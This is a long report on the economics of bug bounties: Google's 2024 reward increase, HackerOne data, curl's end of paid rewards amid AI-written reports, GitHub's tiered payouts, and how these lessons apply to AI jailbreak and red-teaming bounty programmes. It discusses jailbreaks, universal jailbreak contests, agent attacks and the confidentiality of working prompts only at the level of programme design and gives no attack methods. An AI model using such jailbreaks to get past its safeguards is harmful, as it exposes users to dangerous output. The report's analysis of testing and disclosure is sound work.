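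It is unclear how many companies still pay for findings of bias. The Edinburgh survey found that some vendors had begun paying for them, although few accept content problems of any kind. Judged contests for attacks on AI agents continue, including Gray Swan's in October 2026, but the entrants know which harmful action they have to cause. OpenAI's safety bounty emphasizes reproducible problems and clear fixes, so the headache gap would also be a poor candidate for it, because the gap changes about one answer in ten and has no obvious remedy.

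For a finding like that, a contest is probably most useful as a cheap first search. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers could hire people who repeatedly submit helpful reports and, after vetting, give them deeper access to the system. A sponsor could do much the same with grants. Twitter's prize fund would have paid a researcher for only a few weeks, but the contest raised several questions that deserved longer study, including whether Verő's pattern held across the other 1,015 topics.

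## Do higher rewards bring more reports or better ones?

When a company raises a reward, it pays more for every valid report, including those it would have received anyway. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how many extra reports it attracts and how serious they are. The best evidence comes from rewards for ordinary security bugs, especially Google's increase in July 2024.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in reports that follows a 1% change in the reward. If a 1% higher reward brings 0.2% more reports, the elasticity is 0.2. For larger changes, a common simplification is to assume that the elasticity is the same at every price, which gives:

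new reports ÷ old reports = (new reward ÷ old reward)^elasticity

Doubling the reward doubles the number of reports if the elasticity is 1, but increases it by only about 15% if the elasticity is 0.2.

How much a higher reward increases reporting probably depends on the kind of reporter. A pharmacy customer who comes across a jailbreak by accident needs ten minutes to report it, and would probably do so as readily for $50 as for $500. A freelance tester who needs three weeks, or 120 hours, to find something serious would earn about $17 an hour from a $2,000 reward and $50 an hour from a $6,000 one. She might not start the work for $2,000, but she might well for $6,000.

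### Google's price rise

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main security bounty since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive domains, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. It also raised rewards for flaws in ordinary products but left those for its lowest-priority applications almost unchanged.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to see what happened next. Most of the team work at Google. Their data cover 957 distinct bugs that staff had confirmed as vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. They left out bugs from research grants or live events, but included those in Google's cloud products, which got a separate programme with similar rewards in October 2024. They compared these with 367 bugs from Google's abuse and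 open-source programmes, which had kept their old rewards.

The table shows monthly averages before and after the rise. "High merit" means reviewers marked the report as exceptionally good. A single bug can appear in several rows. The Tier 0 averages are estimates calculated from the reported increase of three a month and the change in Tier 0's share of all bugs.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
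|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The total rose by 37%, while the average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the elasticity of 0.21. The elasticity was far higher for high-merit and Tier 0 bugs. But the Tier 0 estimate has a wide interval because it depends on about six bugs in the 18 months before rewards rose and 20 in the six months after.

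Dividing one percentage change by the other also exaggerates the differences when the changes are this large. Fitting the constant-elasticity formula to the same averages gives about 0.3 for all bugs, 1.2 for high-merit bugs and a little under 3 for Tier 0. The order is the same, but the Tier 0 response is smaller.

Average payment is also an imperfect measure of price. In the two comparison programmes it rose by 76% even though the price lists stayed the same, presumably because researchers reported different bugs. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme may also have come from more valuable bugs. If so, the true price rise was smaller and the overall elasticity somewhat higher than 0.21.

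### Did the higher rewards cause the increase?

If people had been reporting more bugs every month for two years, the later average would be higher even if Google had never changed its rewards. To account for such a trend, Wang and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measured the gap between the two lines at the moment of the change. A steady trend would continue smoothly from one line to the next, so a sudden jump is better evidence that the rewards made a difference.

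For all bugs, the estimated jump was about ten a month, but the 95% interval ran from eight fewer to 28 more. If the rewards had no effect, the chance of a gap at least that large would be 0.27 (the p-value). The data are therefore compatible with no effect on the total.

The monthly count jumped by 2.3 for Tier 0 bugs (p = 0.028), 4.0 for high-merit bugs (p = 0.067), and 6.3 for bugs of high or critical severity (p = 0.42). As the team say, the Tier 0 result is the closest thing to causal evidence in the study. It is not overwhelming, because they tested several kinds of bug, and each extra test raises the odds of getting a low p-value by chance.

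The method could also miss a real effect. A serious bug can take months to find, so a tester who began work in July might not have reported anything until autumn. The team also looked for a change in the slope of the line, which would show a gradual response, but found no clear change for any kind of bug.

The increase in the total disappears when the team remove cloud bugs, which had made up roughly 40% of the main programme's reports, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remain. Publicity for the new cloud programme may have brought in some of the extra reports, and a large grant in December drew several top researchers away from the rest of the main programme.

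Another possible explanation for part of the Tier 0 increase is that staff began to put similar bugs in higher tiers. Google changed the categories in its published price list when it changed the prices. Afterwards, the share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers normal Google products, fell by about half, and the shares in Tiers 0 and 1 rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that testers switched to more valuable targets, but reclassification would have moved the shares in the same way. Reclassification explains the rise in high-merit bugs less well, because reviewers judge merit separately from tier.

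Google's higher rewards probably brought better bug reports, but it is much less certain that they brought more. The figures leave out reports that staff rejected, so they don't show how much extra reading the higher rewards caused.

### Who found the extra bugs

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted something before the rise, from newcomers. Veterans' share of all bugs stayed close to its earlier level. Both groups contributed more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before, and the increase was especially clear among veterans. Some veterans had apparently been able to find serious bugs all along but had not thought the old rewards worth the effort.

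The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Several people account for the difference, and none of the most productive had moved from another Google programme.

The team think there are two types of reporter. Professionals rely on bug hunting for much of their income and respond to the size of the reward. Incidental researchers, who are the majority, report a problem because they happened to come across it or enjoy bug hunting as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but beyond that a larger reward makes little difference. This explanation fits the data well, but the team couldn't test it directly because the records don't show what else the newcomers did for a living.

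Some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' programmes. Google would still benefit, but software users in general would gain less because another company would lose reports. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that launches of new bounties reduced submissions to existing ones, and that higher rewards in the new programmes also had a negative effect on the old ones. A later elasticity study covering more programmes found no statistically significant effect from new programmes.

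### The estimate from HackerOne

That later study is *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021). Ng worked at HackerOne, which gave them access to data on private programmes as well as public ones. They used over 3,800 monthly observations of paid programmes between August 2014 and January 2020 to try to explain how many valid reports each programme received in a month. Their model included the average bounty, the programme's age, how fast the company resolved reports, and the company's industry, size and fame.

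They estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, which received four reports a month. This comes from a coefficient of 0.79 on the logarithm of the bounty, or 0.68 when they compared each programme only with itself over time. Dividing these coefficients by four gives elasticities of 0.20 and 0.17. With the 0.79 coefficient, doubling the bounty brings about half an extra report a month. For a programme that receives 50 reports a month, that would be an increase of about 1%, so the elasticity would be much lower.

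Cause and effect are hard to separate in such a study. Receiving many reports can slow a company down, so slow responses may be a result of high report counts as well as an influence on them. Sridhar and Ng therefore used the response time from three months earlier. They also suspected that new companies joined when HackerOne was doing well, so they predicted the number of new programmes from publicly reported data breaches over the previous nine months. A board might start a bounty after seeing news of breaches, but that news shouldn't directly change how many bugs testers find in another company's code.

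Sridhar and Ng made no similar correction for the bounty itself. A company might raise its rewards because it is getting few reports, and high bounties would then coincide with low report counts even if higher rewards attracted more reports. The model also leaves out severity. In a month when testers concentrate on serious bugs, a company may pay a high average bounty for only a few reports. Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low for this reason.

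Their figure is nevertheless close to Google's 0.21 for all bugs, and the two figures come from quite different methods. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that beginners care least about price and the best testers care most, which matches the pattern at Google.

Bounty size seems to affect the number of reports much less than a programme's age does. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, presumably because testers had already found the easy bugs. Taken literally, the model implies that a company would have to multiply its bounty by more than 40 to make up the difference. That estimate is too far outside normal price changes to be reliable, but it suggests that an ageing programme might do better to add new products to its scope than to raise its bounties.

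### What an extra report costs

Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports a year and pays $1,000 for each. If it triples the reward and the elasticity is 0.2, it will receive about 125 reports, since 3^0.2 is about 1.25. Its spending will rise from $100,000 to about $374,000, so the 25 extra reports will cost about $274,000, or $11,000 each.

Most of the extra money, $200,000, goes on the 100 reports that people would have sent for $1,000. A smaller rise is less wasteful, but still expensive. For a very small increase, the cost of each extra report is:

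old reward × (1 + 1 ÷ elasticity)

At an elasticity of 0.2, this is six times the old reward.

Google's results are in the same range. Multiplying the average payment by the number of bugs suggests that its spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month, while it received 13 more bugs a month. Each extra bug therefore cost about $11,500, seven to eight times the old average payment. This figure understates what Google gained, because the bugs were also more serious on average.

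Raising only the top-tier reward avoids most of the waste. Suppose the company's 100 reports are 90 minor ones at $500 each and ten serious ones at $5,000 each. The table compares three possible outcomes.

| Rewards tripled | Elasticity of serious reports | Extra spending | Extra serious reports | Spending per extra serious report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | $260,000 | 2.5 | $106,000 |
| Serious reports only | 0.2 | $137,000 | 2.5 | $56,000 |
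| Serious reports only | 1 | $400,000 | 20 | $20,000 |

In the first case the company also gets 22 more minor reports, again assuming an elasticity of 0.2, but it pays over $5,500 for each extra one. It would need to value these extra reports very highly to prefer the first case to the second.

The third case assumes that serious reports respond more strongly to rewards, with an elasticity a little below the 1.2 that the formula gives for Google's high-merit bugs. Each extra serious report costs much less, but total spending rises far more because so many people earn rewards. A company therefore needs a larger budget if it expects a strong response than if it expects a weak one. Whether $20,000 is a good price for a report depends on the staff time involved and the harm it prevents.

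The two tiers are separate in these examples, but testers have limited time. If a higher top reward draws them away from minor bugs, the company will receive fewer reports of those. This may have happened with Google's Tier 2 bugs. Wang and colleagues consider such a drop a possible improvement, since reports of medium value also take up staff time.

### Can a small payment put people off?

So far, higher rewards have brought at least as many reports as lower ones. Some behavioural economists think a small payment can bring fewer reports than no payment, because someone who would gladly help for free may see it as a poor wage for the same work.

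The best-known evidence is in Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). In the first of its two experiments, detailed in a 1998 working paper, 160 students in Haifa took a quiz of 50 IQ-style questions. Everyone got 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, while the others also got a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer, depending on their group.

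The unpaid students got 28.4 answers right on average, and those who received a tenth of a shekel got 23.1. The two better-paid groups averaged 34.7 and 34.1, so the tiny payment seemed to lower scores and the larger ones raised them.

Much of the difference in scores came from students who hardly tried. Eleven students in the lowest-paid group got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six in the unpaid group. Without these students, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

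The second experiment is closer to bug reporting, because the volunteers were working for a good cause and could expect public recognition. Ninety pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door, and the organisers told them they would publish how much each pair raised. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs promised 1% of what they raised and 219 for pairs promised 10%.

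The evidence for displacement is weaker than the title suggests. The difference between no pay and the smallest payment had a p-value of about 0.09 in the quiz and 0.10 in the charity collection, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference between the smallest payment and the higher ones was much clearer in the quiz.

By contrast, a larger and later experiment found that very low pay did not reduce effort. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared eighteen ways of motivating people to do a tedious task. Participants without performance pay averaged 1,521 points. According to Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?* (2018), those offered one cent for every 1,000 points, or a cent or two in all, scored 24% more. Experts asked to forecast the result had expected a much worse one. Paying ten times that rate raised scores by 33%, only slightly more.

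The two results may differ because people bring different amounts of goodwill to different tasks. Few people would score points for a stranger out of kindness, so there was little goodwill to lose. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, started from a similar prediction, that payment would displace more motivation in people who had more to begin with. On this view, a small bounty would be more likely to discourage reports from worried parents or committed academics than reports from people who already hunt bugs for money.

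Dessi and Rustichini (2011) discuss another explanation, in which people infer from an offer of money that the task may be difficult or boring. Similarly, if a developer offers $20 for a jailbreak that extracts dangerous medical advice, the person who found it may conclude that the company doesn't think the problem is serious. A prompt and specific thank-you would make a better impression and cost less.

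The two bounty studies can't show whether small payments displace other motives, because every programme they used to estimate elasticity already paid. They compare lower rewards with higher ones, while displacement would show up between no reward and a small one. Sridhar and Ng conclude from their low elasticity estimate that testers have strong motives besides money, including reputation, experience and altruism. Small payments could displace those motives, but the estimate isn't evidence that they do.

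Anthropic's move from an unpaid security programme to a paid one in May 2026 and curl's decision to stop paying are more relevant cases. But Anthropic has not published counts that would show whether its unpaid reporters stayed. Until such figures are available, a sensible precaution is to offer credit for minor reports and pay cash only when people would consider the amount fair. Google already does roughly this with mistakes in its documentation.

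### How far this applies to AI safety findings

Both bounty elasticities are for security bugs, and the displacement experiments did not involve AI. Reporting of AI safety findings could respond quite differently to reward size, particularly when rewards are small.

The weak overall response to higher rewards at Google suggests that people were already reporting most of the easy bugs they could find. Easy jailbreaks are much more plentiful, as the judges at DEF CON found when they offered $50 for an interesting prompt. Raising all rewards might therefore bring a developer many more trivial safety reports, which makes the argument for raising only the top tier stronger for jailbreaks than for security bugs.

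At the upper end, money may attract people more slowly, because few people have the technical skills now needed to attack AI agents. In the short run, a developer that doubles its prize may mostly attract testers from its competitors. Over several years, higher pay could persuade more people to learn the necessary skills, but a six-month study like Google's would be too short to show this.

Testers also need to believe that more effort will improve their results. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which bonuses improved the work when people thought that trying harder would help. A security tester can usually study the code or the network and make gradual progress. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak may spend weeks without knowing whether one exists, so doubling the prize could have less effect than clear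 feedback or payment for partial success.

The Google data include some AI reports, though only from after the main study period. In 2025, Google added AI products to the scope of its abuse programme, one of the two comparison programmes that had not raised their rewards in 2024. Those two programmes then received more high-merit bugs, and most of the additional ones were in the AI products. Widening the scope can evidently bring in good reports, just as a higher reward can. But Google had accepted these bugs as vulnerabilities, and its rules excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

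AI developers have raised their prizes several times, but in ways that make the effect hard to measure. When Anthropic raised its top reward, it also changed its safeguards and some of its questions. A fall in successful attacks could therefore mean that the safeguards improved, even if the extra money had persuaded people to try harder.

OpenAI's doubling of its biology prize in July 2026 is easier to interpret in one respect, because GPT-5.5 stayed in scope for 18 days after the increase. But the programme also became permanent on the day of the increase, and 18 days is very little time to find a universal jailbreak. To estimate how strongly reporting responds to reward size, outsiders would also need the number of valid reports before and after the increase.

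## What happens when weak reports flood a programme, and when the money stops?

If higher rewards also attract more weak reports, a company the size of Google can hire more people to read them. Curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, had a security team of seven, and the project ended its bounty in January 2026 because weak reports took up so much of the team's time. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published numbers from before and after that decision. They concern ordinary security bugs, but AI developers face the same problem when reports become easy to write.

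### Curl's paid years

Curl began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019, at first a few hundred dollars each from donations. An outside sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, later took over the payments. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high, and curl received 20% of the sponsor's money for each award. The rewards therefore cost the project no money, but the bounty took up its maintainers' time.

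Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports by October 2024. Of these, 73 (about 15%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described no real problem. Twenty-seven people had shared $84,260, with 35% going to Harry Sintonen. Stenberg called the bounty an undisputed success. He didn't mind the bad reports much, because the team could usually dismiss one in a few minutes, but he warned that a long, well-written report of an imaginary flaw took far more work to disprove.

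Language models soon made such reports easy to write. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), published that July, reported that about 5% of submissions so far that year had been valid. It classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning incorrect reports that a model had clearly written.

Obvious slop can't explain most of that fall. Excluding it, five of every 80 reports were valid, or about 6%, still far below 15%. The other weak reports came from people who wrote badly without AI, or whose use of AI the team suspected but couldn't prove. The number of reports hadn't grown much yet either, with curl receiving about two a week, roughly the same as a year earlier.

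The number grew later. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026, Stenberg wrote that seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and the year's total had already reached twenty. The bounty ended on 31 January, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

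### The time behind each valid finding

In the July 2025 post, Stenberg wrote that each report engaged three or four people, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for as long as three hours. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours a report. The time the team spends for each real vulnerability is then:

person-hours per valid finding = people × hours each ÷ validity rate

This gives 30 to 240 person-hours at the 2025 validity rate of 5%, and about 10 to 78 at the 2024 rate. Assuming a maintainer's time is worth $50 an hour, the lowest 2025 figure comes to $1,500, which is more than curl's average award of about $1,220.

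The upper figures are too high, because they assume that every report takes four people three hours. Counting the invalid reports separately is more realistic, since some are much easier to dismiss than others. At 5% validity, there are 19 invalid reports for every valid one. If the team can dismiss each in ten minutes, all 19 take just over three hours. If each is convincing enough to occupy three people for an hour and a half, they take about 86 person-hours.

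By the same method, raising validity from 5% to 15% cuts the time spent on invalid reports to a little under a third. Dismissing each invalid report in ten minutes instead cuts that time to about a twenty-seventh. Machine-written reports hurt curl partly because they were so plausible, and a programme that tracks only its validity rate would miss this.

The work also fell unevenly. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he said some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so one bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

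### After the rewards ended

Besides ending payments, curl moved its reporting form from HackerOne to GitHub, the code-hosting service, in February 2026, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes that month. In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg said that fewer reports were arriving but that the change of platform might be the reason. Some slop had already reached the new inbox.

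Only eight reports came in during the GitHub period, and one was valid. That is too few to show an improvement, because even at the earlier validity rate of 5%, there would have been a 34% chance of at least one valid report among eight. The GitHub form lacked features the team wanted, so curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). New reports arrived immediately. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026 that it felt as if they had been waiting for the old inbox to reopen, so the move to GitHub was probably part of the reason the month had been quiet.

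Then the reports got much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as before the slop. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use, but most were of very high quality.

| Period | Cash reward | Reports | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | 477 in all | About 15% |
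| January to early July 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | No | 8 in the month | 1 report |
| March and April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | No | 7 in the week | 1 report |

The validity rate understates the improvement because it excludes reports of ordinary bugs. In 2024, about 35% of reports identified something that needed fixing, whether or not it was a vulnerability. In a later post, Stenberg wrote that ordinary bugs made up about 43% of reports on average in 2026. Together with the 15% that were vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports were useful.

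The workload grew even as the reports improved. By late May, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday the team got 18 within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (*Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026). At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, seven reports a week take about 10 to 84 hours, compared with 3 to 24 for two a week. Unlike a false report, a real vulnerability also needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it and a public advisory. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

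The team then tried accepting no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts (*curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg, 2026). One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract to get around the pause, which Stenberg took to mean that commercial users weren't worried (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026). A less comforting explanation is that many of them don't follow curl's security announcements.

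The team expected an avalanche of reports in August. At the spring rate, over 30 should have built up during the pause. The first arrived half an hour after reopening, but only seven came that week, according to *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026. Perhaps some people had lost interest, or had found that others already knew about their bugs. But in October Stenberg announced 22 vulnerabilities for a single release, one of high severity, and he was soon describing a flood with no end in sight.

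### How much did the money matter?

The share of curl's bug reports that were valid tripled within months of the last payment. Most of the evidence suggests that this happened because AI tools for finding bugs improved at about the same time, rather than because curl stopped paying.

AI tools had already begun to produce good results while curl still paid bounties. In October 2025 the team finished checking 809 possible problems flagged by two of these tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% were real, which amounts to around 120 fixes (*Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025). In December, AI had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication (*Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025). The team also received two reports of pure slop that week, so good and bad uses of AI overlapped for some time.

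When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. He called this an unscientific poll, and people who had seen no change may not have answered. But the end of curl's bounty can't explain the trend in those projects unless they had all stopped paying that winter too. When a reader asked what curl had done to improve its reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, evidently wrote the reply: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

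Ending the rewards may still have kept some weak reports away. Someone who submits a model's guess in the hope of $500 has no reason to do so for nothing. GitHub still pays, and in July 2026 it was complaining about low-effort and AI-generated reports. By Stenberg's account, slop had practically vanished from curl months earlier. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the two programmes cover very different software. Anyone can run curl on a laptop and check a suspected bug, which is harder to do with GitHub's online service.

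Curl received more valid reports after it stopped paying for them. The number of reports doubled and the share that were valid tripled, which means about six times as many valid reports, if 5% is a fair validity rate for the whole of 2025. Stenberg had feared that an unpaid programme would lose skilled professionals, and perhaps it did lose some, but people with good tools more than made up for them. Cheap tools can therefore keep both useful reports and the workload rising in a programme that pays nothing.

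Recognition may also lead people to press weak claims. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug involving web addresses that begin with a dot but declined to give it a CVE number, because an attack would require several very unlikely conditions. In February, after the bounty had closed, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which handles such disputes. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with the project in June. He declined to speculate about the reporter's motive. The reporter filed the original report while curl was still paying bounties, so money can't be ruled out, but a CVE number is also a public credential. Programmes that reward people only with recognition should expect arguments over who gets it.

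### GitHub's two price lists

GitHub kept paying for reports but changed who gets paid the most. According to a summary on daily.dev, it had first tightened its rules by requiring a working demonstration of each attack, asking people to check AI-assisted findings themselves, and replacing cash with merchandise for low-risk findings.

GitHub (2026) made the larger change on 27 July 2026, when it replaced its reward ranges with a fixed reward for each severity level and set up a permanent tier for invited researchers, who get higher rewards and faster replies. Public rewards fell by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub had paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding. It honoured the old rewards for reports already in its queue, which avoided a dispute with the researchers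 who were waiting.

Researchers qualify for the invited tier if their past findings meet the requirement in any one row of this table. The last two columns show the required number of findings multiplied by each price.

| Severity | Public price | Invited price | Findings needed | Worth at public prices | Worth at invited prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $1,750 | $7,000 |
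| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A newcomer who finds two high-severity flaws earns $10,000 for work that would earn an invited researcher $40,000. She gets the higher rates from then on, but they only benefit her if she plans to continue. Someone who happens to find one critical flaw and never looks for another gets a third of the invited rate or less.

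The scheme also gives testers a reason to report minor flaws before critical ones. Suppose a tester has found seven minor flaws and a critical one. If she reports the critical flaw first, she gets $10,000 for it. If she first uses the minor ones to earn an invitation, she can get at least $30,000 for it, but GitHub's users stay exposed to the flaw in the meantime. The risk that someone else will report it first should discourage this, but $20,000 is a lot to gain by waiting a few weeks. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the invited price for whichever finding earns a tester her invitation.

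GitHub's other new rule requires people submitting to the public programme to have a minimum "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of someone's past reports. Newcomers below the minimum get up to four initial submissions. Someone who used all four on guesses that each had a 5% chance of being valid would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one accepted.

That limit will probably shrink the queue more than the cut in rewards. If valid reports respond to rewards as weakly as they did at Google, halving rewards would reduce them by only about 13%. Weak reports might fall further, since people sending guesses have little motive besides money. GitHub announced no target for queue length or the share of valid reports, so outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the redesign worked.

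### What each filter costs an honest newcomer

Every filter turns away some good reports along with the bad. This matters a lot at curl, where most reports come from first-time reporters. AI developers may depend on first-time reporters even more, because customers can discover a jailbreak without knowing anything about security.

| Filter | Cost to a newcomer with a real finding | Use for model safety reports |
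|---|---|---|
| Reputation threshold | May be unable to report at all | Poor, because many finders have no record |
| Submission limit | Little, if the first reports get a fair hearing | Good, if staff test each report often enough |
| Refundable deposit | Money at risk, and a payment method | Poor, especially where jailbreaks earn nothing |
| Required proof | Time, though AI tools now help | Good, if it includes the number of tries |
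| Bonus for report quality | Part of the reward | Good for clear evidence, poor for polished prose |
| Invitation | Lower pay or no access | Good for dangerous subjects, poor for chance discoveries |

Reputation scores work best on people who already have a reputation to lose. HackerOne lowers a person's score when a programme closes their report as not applicable, but Stenberg pointed out that a new user can open another account the following week. Bans have the same weakness, and GitHub's limit of four reports would too, unless the platform can recognise the same person on a second account. A minimum account age, which is on curl's wish list for reporting systems, would slow repeat offenders, but it would also delay an honest person who opened an account to report something serious she had just found.

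A deposit works differently, because it makes a bad guess cost money every time. The reporter gets it back if the finding is valid:

expected gain = chance of acceptance × reward − chance of rejection × deposit

With a $500 reward and a $50 deposit, someone sending guesses that are right 5% of the time loses an average of $22.50 per report, while someone who is 90% sure of a finding gains an average of $445. In theory, the deposit would discourage guesses and still leave a strong incentive to report likely findings. Stenberg still thought a fee too hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. A deposit also works badly when there is no reward, because the pharmacy customer whose jailbreak earns nothing would be risking $50 to help the company.

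All these penalties depend on staff being able to tell a false report from a true one, which is harder when a model's answers vary. Suppose an honest tester reports a jailbreak that works 30% of the time. If a reviewer tries it three times, there is a 34% chance that it fails every time. The tester could then lose her deposit, some of her reputation or one of her four submissions for a real finding. With ten tries, that chance falls to about 3%, so AI programmes should set a minimum number of tries before they penalise anyone. HackerOne also lets staff close a report as "informative", with no loss of reputation, which seems fairer for a jailbreak they couldn't reproduce.

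Requiring proof is probably the most useful of the six filters, and proof has become easier to provide. Stenberg says that building a test program to trigger a bug used to be complicated for reporters and now takes a prompt or two. For a jailbreak, the equivalent proof is the exact prompt and the total number of attempts, which the developer can often check against its own records of the conversation.

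But proof that a problem exists doesn't show that it matters. In November 2026, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems but counted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, under a definition they had recently tightened. The same service had earlier found curl's high-severity flaw, so its reports were worth reading. An AI developer that asks only for proof could receive thousands of jailbreaks that work but produce nothing dangerous, much as the DEF CON judges did when they paid $50 for single prompts.

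Quality bonuses, such as OpenAI's extra 15% for well-documented reports, don't discourage bad guesses, because a rejected report earns nothing anyway. They may also reward pages of confident detail that a model can now produce in seconds. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He asks for a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words, partly to check that the reporter understands the flaw. A programme could reasonably pay extra for that paragraph and for careful counts of attempts, but not for length.

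AI developers can also test reports automatically, which most software projects can't. A company can run a submitted jailbreak 100 times on its own model and have a second model grade the answers before any staff read the report. Anthropic's public contest in 2025 graded entries automatically. If checking a false report costs only a few cents of computing time, the company has much less need to screen submitters. Automatic testing wouldn't work as well for an agent attack that depends on a particular web page, or for a bias that appears only across hundreds of conversations.

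Curl's latest measure is harder to copy. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to use those flaws. He thinks few people will post a serious one there by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. That may not hold for jailbreaks, because someone who gets a chatbot to discuss chemistry may not know enough chemistry to tell whether the answer is harmless. A public post would then share the answer before an expert had checked it.

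## How do secrecy, legal protection and access affect who reports?

Anyone can read curl's reports of minor flaws, but the AI developers that offer the largest prizes for jailbreaks ask testers to sign a confidentiality agreement before they start. A tester can earn money for a finding but can't show it to anyone, which suits some people much better than others. Testers also have to consider whether the developer could ban or sue them, and whether it will let them test the system at all.

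### What testers have to keep secret

People who join Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without the company's consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The agreement also bars them from disclosing the test questions, details of the safeguards and models, the names of other participants, and anything else about the programme, which presumably includes whether a tester won.

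OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology prize covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI had used the same wording in July 2025. Because it covers communications, a tester who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected her report can't publish the correspondence to make her case.

A doctoral student who finds a universal jailbreak through Anthropic's programme could earn up to $35,000, but she could tell her examiners and future employers only that she took part, unless the company lets her publish. The terms don't specify when the company would agree. They let Anthropic use and share her submissions indefinitely, so it may publish them itself. If she works independently, she can write a paper but gives up the prize.

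The freelance tester gives up less because she mainly needs the income. Even she would probably like to show clients what she found, and being allowed to say that she took part is a poor substitute.

It is hard to tell how many people these terms put off, because programmes' figures leave out anyone who declines to sign. The researcher who publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have needed Anthropic's consent to make that claim as a participant. But people also post jailbreaks for attention, so this is only weak evidence that confidentiality drives researchers away.

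### Does the secrecy protect anyone?

The usual argument for secrecy is that a published method could help attackers. Anthropic says only that its agreement exists "to protect Program confidentiality". It gives a clearer reason for asking to coordinate the publication of ordinary security flaws, which is to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others.

The reason for keeping a missing access check secret mostly disappears once the fix is in place. For a jailbreak, it may last much longer, because other phrasings can still work after the fix. The same trick may also work on another company's model, or on a downloaded model that nobody can update. There is therefore a good case for keeping a working prompt secret long after the developer considers the problem solved.

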